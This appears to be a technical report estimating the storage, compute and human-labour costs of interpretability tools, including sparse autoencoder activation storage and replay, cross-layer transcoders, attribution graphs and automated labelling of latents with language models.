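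The rule also compares storage with a single regeneration, whereas each site in Gemma Scope served about ten training runs (two widths at five sparsity levels). Ten regenerations would cost about $2,000 per site at half of peak speed and $2.50 an hour. Storing the activations on owned disks for 100 days would cost $380. Storing them with Amazon would still save money at $800 for 10 days, but not at $8,000 for 100 days. Cloud users therefore have a strong reason to finish all their training quickly and then delete the data.

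Disks have become more expensive since Standard Intelligence built its cluster. Club386's *HDD prices climb 46% in just four months* reports that prices rose by an average of 46% in the four months to January 2026, and that a 24-terabyte Toshiba data-centre drive went from €386 to €602. Tom's Hardware's *Hard drive prices have surged by an average of 46 percent* gives a price of $500 for a 24-terabyte Seagate drive, or $21 per terabyte, while Standard Intelligence paid $10 per terabyte for mostly used drives. Drives make up less than a third of the lab's monthly cost, so paying $21 would raise the total only from about $1 to $1.30 per terabyte a month.

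Availability may be the bigger problem. Western Digital's chief executive said the company was "pretty much sold out" for 2026, according to the storage specialist Glenn Lockwood. By July, customers had reserved most of one manufacturer's data-centre capacity into 2028, according to an earnings call quoted in PC Server & Parts' *Hard Drive Shortage 2026* (2026). A research group that can't get disks has to pay cloud prices, regenerate its activations, or store fewer of them.

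### Reading and writing fast enough

Cheap disks are only useful if they can deliver activations as fast as the autoencoder uses them. In DeepMind's timing of a wide autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a batch of 4,096 activations (59 megabytes) took 45 milliseconds, so the training run reads 1.3 gigabytes per second. This agrees with the figure of more than 1 GiB per second that Lieberum and colleagues give for a single run. Ten runs on one site, each reading separately, would need 13 gigabytes per second, slightly more than the 12.5 gigabytes per second that the network connection of Standard Intelligence's entire cluster carries.

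Lieberum and colleagues solved this by placing shared servers between the disks and the training runs. Several servers handle each site and layer, and each reads its own slice of the data into a buffer. All the runs on that site take their batches from these buffers, so one read from disk can serve every width and sparsity level. The runs progress at different speeds because wide autoencoders take longer per batch and some jobs crash. Each run therefore records which batches it has used, and the servers reread the data for any run that has fallen behind. As a result, different autoencoders train on somewhat different data in a different order, which Lieberum and colleagues accepted for speed.

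Reading stored activations becomes the bottleneck only when training can process them faster than they can be read. *Training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes* describes an autoencoder with 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small, trained on a cheap cloud chip. With an ordinary design, the chip could process only about 50 megabytes of activations per second, so reading easily kept up. A design that sends each activation through just one part of the autoencoder raised this to about 550 megabytes per second. Standard tools for downloading from Amazon's storage could sustain no more than 250, so the project needed its own code, which fetched many pieces at once and exceeded 1,000. Training on 300 million activations then took 26 minutes.

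Writing activations to storage can be harder than reading them back. At half its peak speed, an H100 runs Gemma 2 9B on about 27,000 tokens per second. Saving the activations from all 126 sites at that rate would require writing 48 gigabytes per second from a single chip. A developer who wants every site therefore has to slow the model down, spread the writing over many machines, or run the model several times and save a few sites each time. Collection then occupies chips for longer than one would estimate from the FLOP count.

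Upload speed limited Tilde Research's *Activault*, a program that collects activations and stores them in the cloud. Its developers tried faster software for running the subject model, but the whole job took about as long as before because the uploads could not keep up. Fast software did help Goodfire, cutting its job with Kimi K2 Thinking from nearly a week to six hours. A model of that size produces activations slowly, so at 14,000 tokens per second and 11 kilobytes per token, each of Goodfire's machines had to write only about 150 megabytes per second. Goodfire also had the chips copy each activation into a spare area of their own memory and continue running the model while other parts of the machine moved the data to disk.

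### Replaying a smaller set of activations

An autoencoder can train on the same stored activation more than once. Koriagin and colleagues (2026) measured how much a developer can reuse stored activations before the autoencoder gets worse.

They fixed the total number of activations each autoencoder trained on and varied how many were distinct. In some runs every activation was new, while in others they stored between 1/2 and 1/128 of the total and cycled through this buffer until they reached the same total. Eight buffer sizes, four autoencoder widths and three training lengths gave 96 runs, all on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B.

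Very small buffers clearly reduced explained variance. With 16K latents and 128 million training tokens, it was 0.639 when every activation was new and 0.580 when the buffer held only 1 million activations. Beyond a certain size, a larger buffer made almost no difference. The next table gives the smallest buffer that scored within 0.005 of the best for each width and training length, with the storage saving in brackets.

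| Width | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 8 million (16×) | 20 million (32×) | 20 million (64×) |
| 32K | 16 million (8×) | 40 million (16×) | 40 million (32×) |
| 64K | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 80 million (16×) |
| 128K | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 160 million (8×) |

In the longest runs, doubling the autoencoder's width doubled the buffer size needed. Once the autoencoder had seen enough text for its width, training for longer made little difference to that size, so the storage saving grows with the length of training. At 2 bytes per number, 1.28 billion activations from one layer take 9.5 TiB. A buffer of 160 million takes 1.2 TiB, and one of 20 million takes 153 GiB, which fits on an ordinary laptop's drive.

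The saving of 8 to 64 times is for the smallest buffer that passed. Koriagin and colleagues ran each setting only once, so a cautious developer might choose the next size up, which would halve the saving to between 4 and 32 times. Tightening the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.0025 also doubled the required buffer for three of the four widths at 640 million tokens.

Koriagin and colleagues also fitted a formula to the results, adapted from earlier work on training language models with limited text. It converts a replayed buffer into the number of new activations that would be equally useful. For a buffer of U activations, each repeated R times after its first use,

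effective count = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

The constant R\* describes how quickly repetition loses its value. When R is much smaller than R\*, a repeated activation is almost as good as a new one. When R is much larger, further repetition adds nothing, and the effective count levels off at U × (1 + R\*). The fit gives

R\* = 103.3 × W^(−0.526)

explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 × W^(−0.486) − 0.440 × (effective count)^(−0.477)

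where W is the width in thousands of latents and the effective count is in millions. R\* is about 24 for a width of 16K and 8 for 128K, so wide autoencoders get less out of repetition.

The 128K autoencoder in the table's last column trained on 160 million activations eight times, so R is 7 and the effective count is about 910 million. According to the formula, training on 1.28 billion new activations would have raised the explained variance by only 0.003. With a buffer of 10 million activations, each used 128 times, the effective count would be 90 million, and the explained variance would be about 0.04 lower than with all-new activations.

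The formula is accurate enough for choosing a rough buffer size. Its typical error is 0.005, as large as the tolerance. For six of the twelve combinations of width and training length, it gave the same buffer size as the measurements, and for the other six it gave the next size up.

The same levelling-off appeared in other settings, all with 32K latents: an early and a late layer of the Llama model, three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and two other types of autoencoder, including the type DeepMind used for Gemma Scope. Forty million activations were enough for Python code, as for web text, but mathematical text needed 80 million.

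Koriagin and colleagues looked beyond explained variance by running four of the tests in SAEBench on autoencoders of three widths. Accuracy at detecting chosen properties of a text hardly changed with buffer size. Scores for how well a language model could describe the latents were high throughout, although the two wider autoencoders needed 160 million activations to get close to their best. Feature absorption, a fault in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover, became more common with larger buffers at two of the widths.

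Rare concepts, which barely affect explained variance, are a more serious worry. A concept that occurs once in every 10 million tokens would appear about twice in a buffer of 20 million, with roughly a 14% chance of not appearing at all. Replaying the buffer 64 times would only repeat those two examples, whereas the same number of new tokens, 1.28 billion, would provide about 128 different ones. Developers looking for rare behaviour should therefore be wary of choosing a buffer by explained variance, or should add text likely to contain that behaviour.

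Nobody has tested replay at the scale of Gemma Scope. The experiments went up to 128K latents, 1.28 billion training tokens and models with 8 billion parameters, and they covered only the residual stream. If the formula extends to DeepMind's 8 billion tokens, a buffer of about 320 million tokens would be enough for a 128K autoencoder. That would have cut storage for the two main models 25-fold, from 17 PiB to about 0.7 PiB.

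Replay also reduces the compute needed for collection, because the subject model processes only the text in the buffer. For a wide autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B, collecting an activation takes three times as much compute as training on it. At that ratio, replaying a buffer 25 times would cut the total compute by a factor of 3.6 compared with running the subject model throughout training. The gain would be negligible in a large suite that shares its activations, because collection is a tiny part of the total. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

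### Fewer bytes per number

Koriagin and colleagues halved the space by storing each number in 2 bytes instead of 4. DeepMind could probably have done the same, because Lieberum and colleagues found a negligible difference in quality when they ran their finished autoencoders and the Gemma models at 16-bit precision. That test did not involve training on 16-bit activations, but it suggests that the extra precision matters little.

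Storing each number in 1 byte loses more information. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes software for training cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. Training requires the input and output of every MLP at the same time, so the activations soon fill several terabytes even for a small model. The software rounds each number to one of 256 levels, with a separate scale for each layer, and then applies a general-purpose compression program. Together these steps make the files up to 3.6 times smaller, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

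Draye and colleagues describe a training run on 300 million tokens for Llama-3.2-1B in which compression reduced the activations from about 20 terabytes to around 4. (A factor of 3.6 would leave about 5.5, so one of these figures must be approximate.) The finished transcoder had an explained variance of about 0.75, in the range that earlier implementations reached, so the rounding evidently didn't ruin it. Only a second run on unrounded activations would show how much the rounding reduced its quality.

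Average scores may also miss some of the damage here. When Goodfire compared 72 matched autoencoders trained at different precisions, lower precision caused almost no loss on the standard tests but increased the reconstruction error on rare tokens with very large activations. Those experiments varied the precision of training, not of the stored data, but unusually large activations are also hard to round well when a whole layer shares one scale.

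Compressing activations without rounding them saves less space. Each residual stream activation in Kimi K2 Thinking has 7,168 numbers, so 3 billion activations would take 43 terabytes at 2 bytes per number. Goodfire's 33 terabytes would be about a quarter less.

Lower precision and replay can be combined. With 2 bytes per number and a buffer of 320 million tokens, the activations for the two main Gemma 2 models would take about 380 terabytes, or 16 of the 24-terabyte drives that Tom's Hardware priced at $500 each.

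### Training without stored activations

A developer can also avoid storing activations by running the subject model during training and passing each activation straight to the autoencoder. Draye and colleagues include this option in their software and recommend it when disk space is short or when a researcher is trying out different designs. For repeated training, they found stored activations faster once the developer had reused each one often enough to make up for the time spent writing it to disk.

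Tilde Research adds two practical objections to discarding activations after training. Other researchers can't repeat the work on exactly the same data, and describing the latents later requires running the subject model again to find the passages where each latent is active.

In principle, one run of the subject model could supply activations to every autoencoder in a suite at once, which would avoid both storing the activations and recomputing them. For Gemma 2 9B, this would mean holding about 1,260 autoencoders in memory, with roughly 670 billion parameters in total. At 16 bytes per parameter for the weights and other training state, they would need about 11 terabytes of memory, the capacity of about 130 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

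A large company has that many chips, but it would have to choose every width, sparsity level and learning rate correctly at the start, because correcting a mistake would mean running the subject model again. Lieberum and colleagues agreed that generating activations during training would be better if they knew the exact settings in advance. They stored theirs so they could vary the sparsity level separately from the other settings and retrain autoencoders when needed.

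## What does it cost to trace a computation across layers?

Single-layer tools describe each part of a language model separately. To follow a computation from input to answer, researchers also need to know how latents at one layer affect those at later layers. The best-known tool for this, the cross-layer transcoder, can have more than 40 times as many parameters as the model it describes. Interpreting its results used to take experts hours per prompt, but language models can now do some of that work for a few cents.

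### Why separate layers are not enough

Gemma 2 2B answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A sparse autoencoder on one of its middle layers might show an active latent for Texas, but that would not establish whether the model used its representation of Texas to reach the answer or went from Dallas to Austin without using it. MLPs in the layers between two latents combine their inputs nonlinearly, so the earlier latent's effect on the later one depends on everything else in the activation.

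Transcoders make these effects easier to calculate because they replace the MLPs. If researchers also fix the attention patterns at their values on the prompt, each latent's direct effect on a later one is a product of known numbers. But when each layer has its own transcoder, latents in different layers tend to represent the same concept. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next.

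Their alternative, developed at Anthropic, was the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a latent that reads at one layer helps to predict the MLP output there and at every later layer. For layer ℓ,

a(ℓ) = σ(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))  (the encoder)

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)  (the decoders)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, a(ℓ) holds the strengths of the latents that read at layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. A single latent can now represent Copenhagen throughout the model. But all the layers have to train together, because each prediction includes contributions from every earlier layer.

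### Counting the decoders

In a model with L layers, a latent that reads at the first layer has L decoder vectors, and one that reads at the last layer has a single decoder vector. The average is (L + 1)/2. Each latent also has one encoder vector, so a CLT with F latents in total and activations of d numbers has

parameters = F × d × (1 + (L + 1)/2)

A single-layer transcoder has only two vectors per latent, so a CLT is (L + 3)/4 times as large as a set of single-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents. That is about 7 times for Gemma 2 2B and 11 times for Gemma 2 9B. If the number of latents per layer stays fixed, F also grows with depth, and the CLT's parameter count grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Going from 40 layers to 80 multiplies the parameter count by 3.9.

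Ameisen and colleagues published estimates for two Gemma models. The table compares them with the formula, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 |
| Numbers per activation | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Latents across all layers | 2 million | 5 million |
| CLT parameters (formula) | 67 billion | 403 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
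| FLOP (formula) | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 7.3 × 10²¹ |
| FLOP (Anthropic's estimate) | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| H100-hours at half of peak speed | 210 | 3,844 |
| Price at $2.50 per H100-hour | $525 | $9,600 |

The formula's estimates are about 5% higher than Anthropic's figures. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Gemma 2 9B would have 44 times as many parameters as the model, but training it would take about 1.6% of the model's pretraining compute because it would be trained on much less text. That is about a ninth of the compute DeepMind used for Gemma Scope.

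Memory is a bigger obstacle for small groups than price. At 16 bytes per parameter, the larger CLT needs 6.4 terabytes, the combined memory of about 80 H100s. The run would take two days on that many chips, but a group with only eight could not fit the CLT in their memory.

Real runs can also be less efficient than the estimates assume. The CLT that Draye and colleagues trained on Llama-3.2-1B has 65,536 latents at each of 16 layers. By the formula, it has 20 billion parameters, and training it on 300 million tokens should take 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 20 H100-hours at half of peak speed. The run actually took 136 H100-hours (17 hours on eight H100s). At that efficiency, the CLT for Gemma 2 9B would take about 25,000 H100-hours and cost $63,000.

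Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained several larger CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. These had between 300,000 and 30 million latents, and the largest was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic has published neither the compute for these runs nor the size of Haiku, so the formula can give only a hypothetical figure. If Haiku had the same depth and activation length as Gemma 2 9B, the largest run would have taken about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 32 times the estimate for Gemma 2 9B. That is about 123,000 H100-hours, which would cost roughly $300,000 at $2.50 an hour.

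### Network traffic

When a tool doesn't fit on one chip, developers usually divide its latents among many. Each chip calculates what its latents contribute to the prediction, and the chips add up these contributions over the network. For a single-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 9B, the predictions for a batch of 4,096 tokens take up 29 megabytes at 2 bytes per number. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) predicts the outputs of all 42 layers, so the same batch takes up 1.2 gigabytes. According to Ameisen and colleagues, each chip does as much arithmetic for a CLT as for a single-layer transcoder, but a CLT multiplies the network capacity needed by the number of layers.

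In an August 2025 report on attempts by researchers from several organizations to replicate this work, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe another way to divide the tool across chips. Each chip holds a slice of every decoder vector and calculates the corresponding slice of the outputs. The chips then need to exchange only a list of the active latents and their strengths. With 200 active latents and 8 bytes for each, the list takes 1.6 kilobytes per token, compared with 300 kilobytes for the predictions.

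Collecting the training data also takes disk space and network bandwidth. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that storing activations for a billion tokens from all layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes over 130 terabytes, although compression can reduce this. The main reason to store so much is to shuffle the activations, so that each batch mixes tokens from many texts. Evidence conflicts on whether shuffling is necessary. Ameisen and colleagues got significantly worse results without it, while the replication found that omitting it made training less stable but had little effect on the finished tool. If the replication's finding holds for large models, developers could train CLTs while running the subject model and store very little.

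### Skipping the zeros

Most of the arithmetic in a CLT is multiplication by zero, since perhaps 200 of 5 million latents are active on a given token. A sparse kernel is a program that avoids this work by fetching and adding only the decoder vectors of the active latents. The encoder still has to check every latent to find out which ones are active. But it has only one vector per latent, so with a sparse kernel the total computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square.

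Ameisen and colleagues had not built sparse kernels into their training code, but estimated that such kernels could reduce the FLOP count by a factor of up to half the number of layers. For Gemma 2 9B, that factor would be about 21. McDougall and colleagues did use sparse kernels for the multi-layer tools in Gemma Scope 2, and found that the effective computation grew about linearly with depth.

Sparse kernels reduce running time by much less than they reduce the FLOP count. In an ordinary matrix multiplication, the chip fetches a decoder vector from memory once and uses it for many tokens. A sparse kernel has to fetch the vectors separately for each token, so memory speed limits it. Draye and colleagues found that with 65,536 latents, the sparse method was faster only when fewer than about 100 were active. At about 100, the two methods take equally long, although the sparse one does only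 about 1/650 of the decoder's arithmetic. Their software therefore starts with ordinary multiplication and switches to the sparse method once few enough latents are active. In the Llama run, the average number of active latents fell below 100 about a third of the way through training.

Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, so memory still grows with the square of depth. Lindsey and colleagues tested a smaller design, the incremental CLT, in which latents from different layers share the decoder that writes to a given layer. It needs no more computation than single-layer transcoders with the same number of latents. On GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, it did about as well as single-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters. It matched a full CLT when they added a direct linear connection from each MLP's input to its output. The researchers were still working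 out how much weight to give this result.

### Starting from single-layer tools

McDougall and colleagues saved further time by building their multi-layer tools from single-layer ones they had already trained. Joining the single-layer tools produced many duplicates, because neighbouring layers had separate latents for the same concept. They therefore selected latents layer by layer, starting with the earliest. For each one they selected, they marked the most similar latents at later layers as already covered, so that selection from those layers would favour different concepts.

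The tool made by combining single-layer tools starts with too many active latents per token. The target for this number is therefore set high at first and lowered over 50,000 steps, which keeps training stable. In a multi-layer autoencoder trained this way, the decoder vectors stayed fairly similar to their starting values, which suggests that the single-layer tools had already learned much of what was needed. The method shortens training because single-layer tools are easier to train in parallel. DeepMind has not published how many hours it saved, and the saving would be smaller for a developer without an existing single-layer suite.

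Even with sparse kernels and this head start, Gemma Scope 2 has full CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The three larger models have multi-layer autoencoders that each cover only four layers. A likely reason is the number of parameters a full CLT needs. A CLT for the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B, with as many latents per layer as in Anthropic's estimate for Gemma 2 9B, would have 1.3 trillion parameters and need the memory of about 260 H100s.

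### What the money buys

A direct test of a CLT is to replace all the subject model's MLPs with the CLT's predictions and see whether the most likely next token stays the same. Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer research model and their largest CLT for it, which had 10 million latents. The token matched on 50% of the test prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the test left out the easiest cases. In an independent replication, Goodfire reached 59% with an average of 79 active latents.

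Claude 3.5 Haiku was harder to reproduce than the 18-layer model. Its CLT had 30 million latents, three times as many as the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, and used more of them on each token, but its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5%. When researchers study a particular prompt, they add back what the CLT failed to reproduce at each layer, so that the output matches the original exactly. These additions appear in the results as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. On one disguised request for malware, almost everything the analysis found on the disguised words was error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

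The method holds attention patterns fixed, so it can show what information moved between tokens but not why attention moved it. For example, on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it traced the answer "B" to a latent that activates on text following "(b)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

A developer could instead spend the same money on single-layer transcoders with more latents. Ameisen and colleagues found that, at a fixed training cost, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) did better than single-layer ones on some measures and about equally well on others, because they needed far fewer latents to reach a given quality. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar result on GPT-2 when they compared CLTs with 32,768 latents per layer to single-layer transcoders with 131,072, which have about the same number of parameters. The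 CLTs generally did better, though the single-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse".

The CLT's clearest advantage is that it gives shorter explanations. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders. A researcher who has to interpret every step by hand may find the shorter paths worth the extra resources. Single-layer transcoders are a reasonable choice for someone with limited hardware memory or no experience of training across many chips, and they are available ready-made for many more models.

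### Can a cross-layer transcoder skip a step?

Shorter paths may leave out steps the model takes. On the Copenhagen prompt, the single-layer transcoders also showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, and the two concepts then reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The CLT's version shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that if the model works this way, the CLT misrepresents it.

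The training objective can encourage such omissions. Suppose a model works out B from A and then C from B. In a CLT, the latent for A can write C directly into the later layer, so B seems to play no part. Extra decoders add little to the sparsity penalty because Ameisen and colleagues based it on the length of a latent's concatenated decoder vectors. If a latent writes equally strongly to nine layers, the concatenated vector is only three times as long as for one layer, so the penalty is at most three times as large, whereas nine separate latents would incur nine times the penalty. A CLT can therefore score well on accuracy and sparsity while omitting an intermediate step, which is a serious fault if the purpose is to check whether a model reasoned its way to an answer.

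Single-layer transcoders also have a weakness, because if one latent in a long chain is missing, the researcher can't trace the path any further back. More importantly, researchers can test a proposed step by changing it in the original model. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used a CLT on the Dallas prompt and found latents for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When they reversed and amplified the Texas latents and strengthened those for California, Gemma 2 2B's most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. At least in this case, the CLT had kept the intermediate step, and that step affected the answer.

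Broader tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues used the CLT to calculate how strongly one latent influences another, then measured how the second latent changed when they switched off the first in the original model. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the original model and in the CLT-based copy, the effects were similar one layer later but differed more over the following layers. Larger CLTs were, if anything, slightly less faithful by this test, so a bigger training budget may not solve the problem.

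Limiting how many layers each latent can write to might reduce compute and storage and make the CLT more faithful. Lindsey and colleagues list this as an open question. If each latent in the Gemma 2 9B example wrote to at most five layers, the CLT would have about a quarter as many parameters. It could still skip steps, but only within those five layers.

### The cost of one graph

The result of tracing a prompt is an attribution graph, a map of which latents influenced which others and the output. To find everything that influenced one latent, the software runs one backward pass through the subject model, and it repeats this for every active latent. With 100 active latents per token, a 20-token prompt needs 2,000 passes. Each takes at most 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because the model's weights need no corrections. For Gemma 2 9B, the total is at most

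2,000 × 2 × 9.2 × 10⁹ × 20 ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

An H100 running at half its peak speed would need about 1.5 seconds. Actual running times are longer, partly because the decoders may not fit in the chip's memory. The software that Hanna and colleagues released keeps the decoders on disk and loads them when needed, so it can run on a single chip. They recommend 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 for larger models. The software also runs on the public website Neuronpedia, where users had made more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025.

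The computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. A prompt 100 times as long has 100 times as many active latents, and each backward pass covers 100 times as many tokens, so tracing it takes 10,000 times as much computation. Tracing a 2,000-token prompt on Gemma 2 9B takes about four H100-hours and produces a table with 40 billion possible connections. Ameisen and colleagues reduced the work by starting from the answer and tracing back only from the most influential latents. They also pruned the finished graphs, which typically removed 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the connections.

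A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes. Researchers have to work out what each latent responds to, then group latents that play the same role into "supernodes". In March 2025, Anthropic said understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. A later estimate is one to two hours per graph. If a researcher's time costs $100 an hour, reading 50 to 100 graphs costs as much as training the CLT for Gemma 2 9B.

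### Automating the reading

Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping latents and found none good enough. A fairly simple approach later worked on short prompts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, describe each latent from five example passages and the words it promotes. The same model then sorted the descriptions into groups called supernodes, starting with the most influential latents, and merged or removed groups that were redundant or irrelevant. This cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 latents and 60 cents for one with about 585.

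The comparison with human work used 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B that people had already annotated. A language model received the description of a supernode, which is a group of latents, and had to pick out the passages that activated those latents. It was right about 82% of the time for the human groups, 82% to 84% for the automatic groups, and 55% for random groups. This shows that the human and automatic groups were coherent, but not that they were the ones that matter for the prompt.

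To deal with that problem, Patel and colleagues wrote a second test of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, each requiring an intermediate state or country. The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of them. Two of the failures were oversights, and in the third the pruned graph contained no such latent. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

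At these prices, researchers can search many graphs for interesting ones instead of choosing a few prompts in advance. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, which would have taken a person 1,000 to 2,000 hours. At 5 cents each, the annotation would cost about $50. Another language model then selected ten graphs for human review, and two of them were interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B was given a sentence about a highway that follows "the North" and continued it with "Fork". Latents for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to name a river.

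Other automatic methods rely less on example passages. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups components by which input words activated them and which outputs they promoted on the prompts under study. It uses raw neurons, so it does not require training a transcoder. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B with questions about state capitals, automatic descriptions of the groups predicted their effects on the output with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for human descriptions. For the influence of input words, both scored about 0.78. The method also found groups of neurons behind a jailbreak that made the model give harmful medical advice.

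Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, labelled groups of latents by observing how the latents respond to a small set of prompts written to test particular concepts. They checked the labels with 44,596 interventions on Gemma 2 2B that swapped one entity for another, and the labelled groups did better than random groups or groups with similar influence. Tests like this use more computation than having a language model judge the labels, but they provide evidence about what a group does in the subject model.

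Automatic reading works less well when the important distinctions are fine. Patel and colleagues also tried their pipeline on arithmetic, where earlier work had found separate latents for the last digit of a sum and for its approximate size, but the automatic labels were too coarse to capture this structure. People had trouble too, and Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled some addition latents when they looked only at example passages. They corrected the labels by plotting each latent's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

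## What does it cost to describe a model's internals in words?

Interpreting latents by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use language models to describe a subject model's internals. A language model can label each latent once, based on passages where the latent is active, and developers can then look up the labels as needed. Developers can also train a language model to take an activation as input and describe it directly.

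Labelling a suite of 30 million latents costs about $30,000 at 2026 prices, and testing the labels thoroughly costs several times more. The main training stage of a direct reader costs about $1,400 for one layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, but every activation it reads afterwards adds to the cost.

### Labelling latents

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages where a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation of the pattern. It then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron responded to each token of a text, a step called simulation. Explanations scored higher when the predictions were closer to the true values, and just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes the procedure as quite compute-intensive but gives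 no price.

Testing a label was more expensive than writing it. In a July 2024 count by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, writing a label took 963 prompt tokens and 30 output tokens, while simulating a latent on only five passages took about 24,000 prompt tokens and 1,600 output tokens. EleutherAI replaced simulation with two easier tests. In detection, the language model picks out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens highlighted, and the language model judges whether those are the tokens that activate the latent. Either test takes about 790 tokens for five passages. EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could process 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

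The cheaper tests don't seem to be worse. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well labels fitted particular passages, and fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation scores. They also found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, were almost as good as those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both were similar in quality to a person's. They had tuned their prompts for Llama, so Claude might have done better with its own. For ordinary latents, a developer has little reason to pay for a frontier model.

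### The bill for 30 million latents

Gemma Scope has a little over 30 million latents, counting each autoencoder at only one sparsity level. At EleutherAI's token counts, labelling 30 million latents takes 29 billion prompt tokens and 0.9 billion output tokens. Each dollar in the price per million input tokens therefore adds $29,000 to the total cost.

The table scales published costs to 30 million latents. The 2026 figures come from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* and from Patel and colleagues' annotation of attribution graphs, which works out to about a tenth of a cent per latent.

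| Task | Language model | Year | Per million latents | 30 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, EleutherAI | GPT-4o mini | 2024 | $160 | $4,800 |
| Label, EleutherAI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | $3,400 | $102,000 |
| Label and grouping, Patel and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 2026 | $1,000 | $30,000 |
| Label with four revisions, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery* | Small model | 2026 | $6,000 | $180,000 |
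| Label with four revisions, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery* | Frontier model | 2026 | Under $130,000 | Under $3.9 million |
| Fuzzing on 100 passages, Paulo and colleagues | Llama 70B | 2024 | $6,760 | $203,000 |
| Fuzzing on 100 passages, Paulo and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | $62,000 | $1.9 million |
| Simulation on 100 passages, Paulo and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | $2.2 million | $66 million |

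Training these autoencoders at one sparsity level would take about 6,600 H100-hours, or $17,000 at $2.50 an hour. Compared with training, labelling their features with GPT-5 mini would cost nearly twice as much, and fuzzing every label with Llama 70B would cost about twelve times as much. Testing a random sample of 10,000 labels would cost only about $70. That would show how good the labels are overall, but not which of the untested labels are wrong.

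Paulo and colleagues' lower estimate of $200 for a million labels seems too low. They showed the language model 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent. At the Llama price implied by their testing costs, those 1,280 tokens alone would cost about $440 per million latents.

Finding the passages takes little compute by comparison, although rare latents need a lot of text. Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens in passages of 256 tokens, and 15% of the latents in a 131K autoencoder never activated. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, 5% never activated. A latent that activates once in 10 million tokens needs about 400 million tokens to supply 40 examples. An H100 at half its peak speed takes about 4 hours to run Gemma 2 9B on that much text, and another 27 hours to run the encoders of all 126 wide autoencoders.

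Some latents have no simple label of this kind. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, although the passages that activate it have no obvious pattern. Such latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output, which requires running the subject model with the latent turned up and reading what the model writes.

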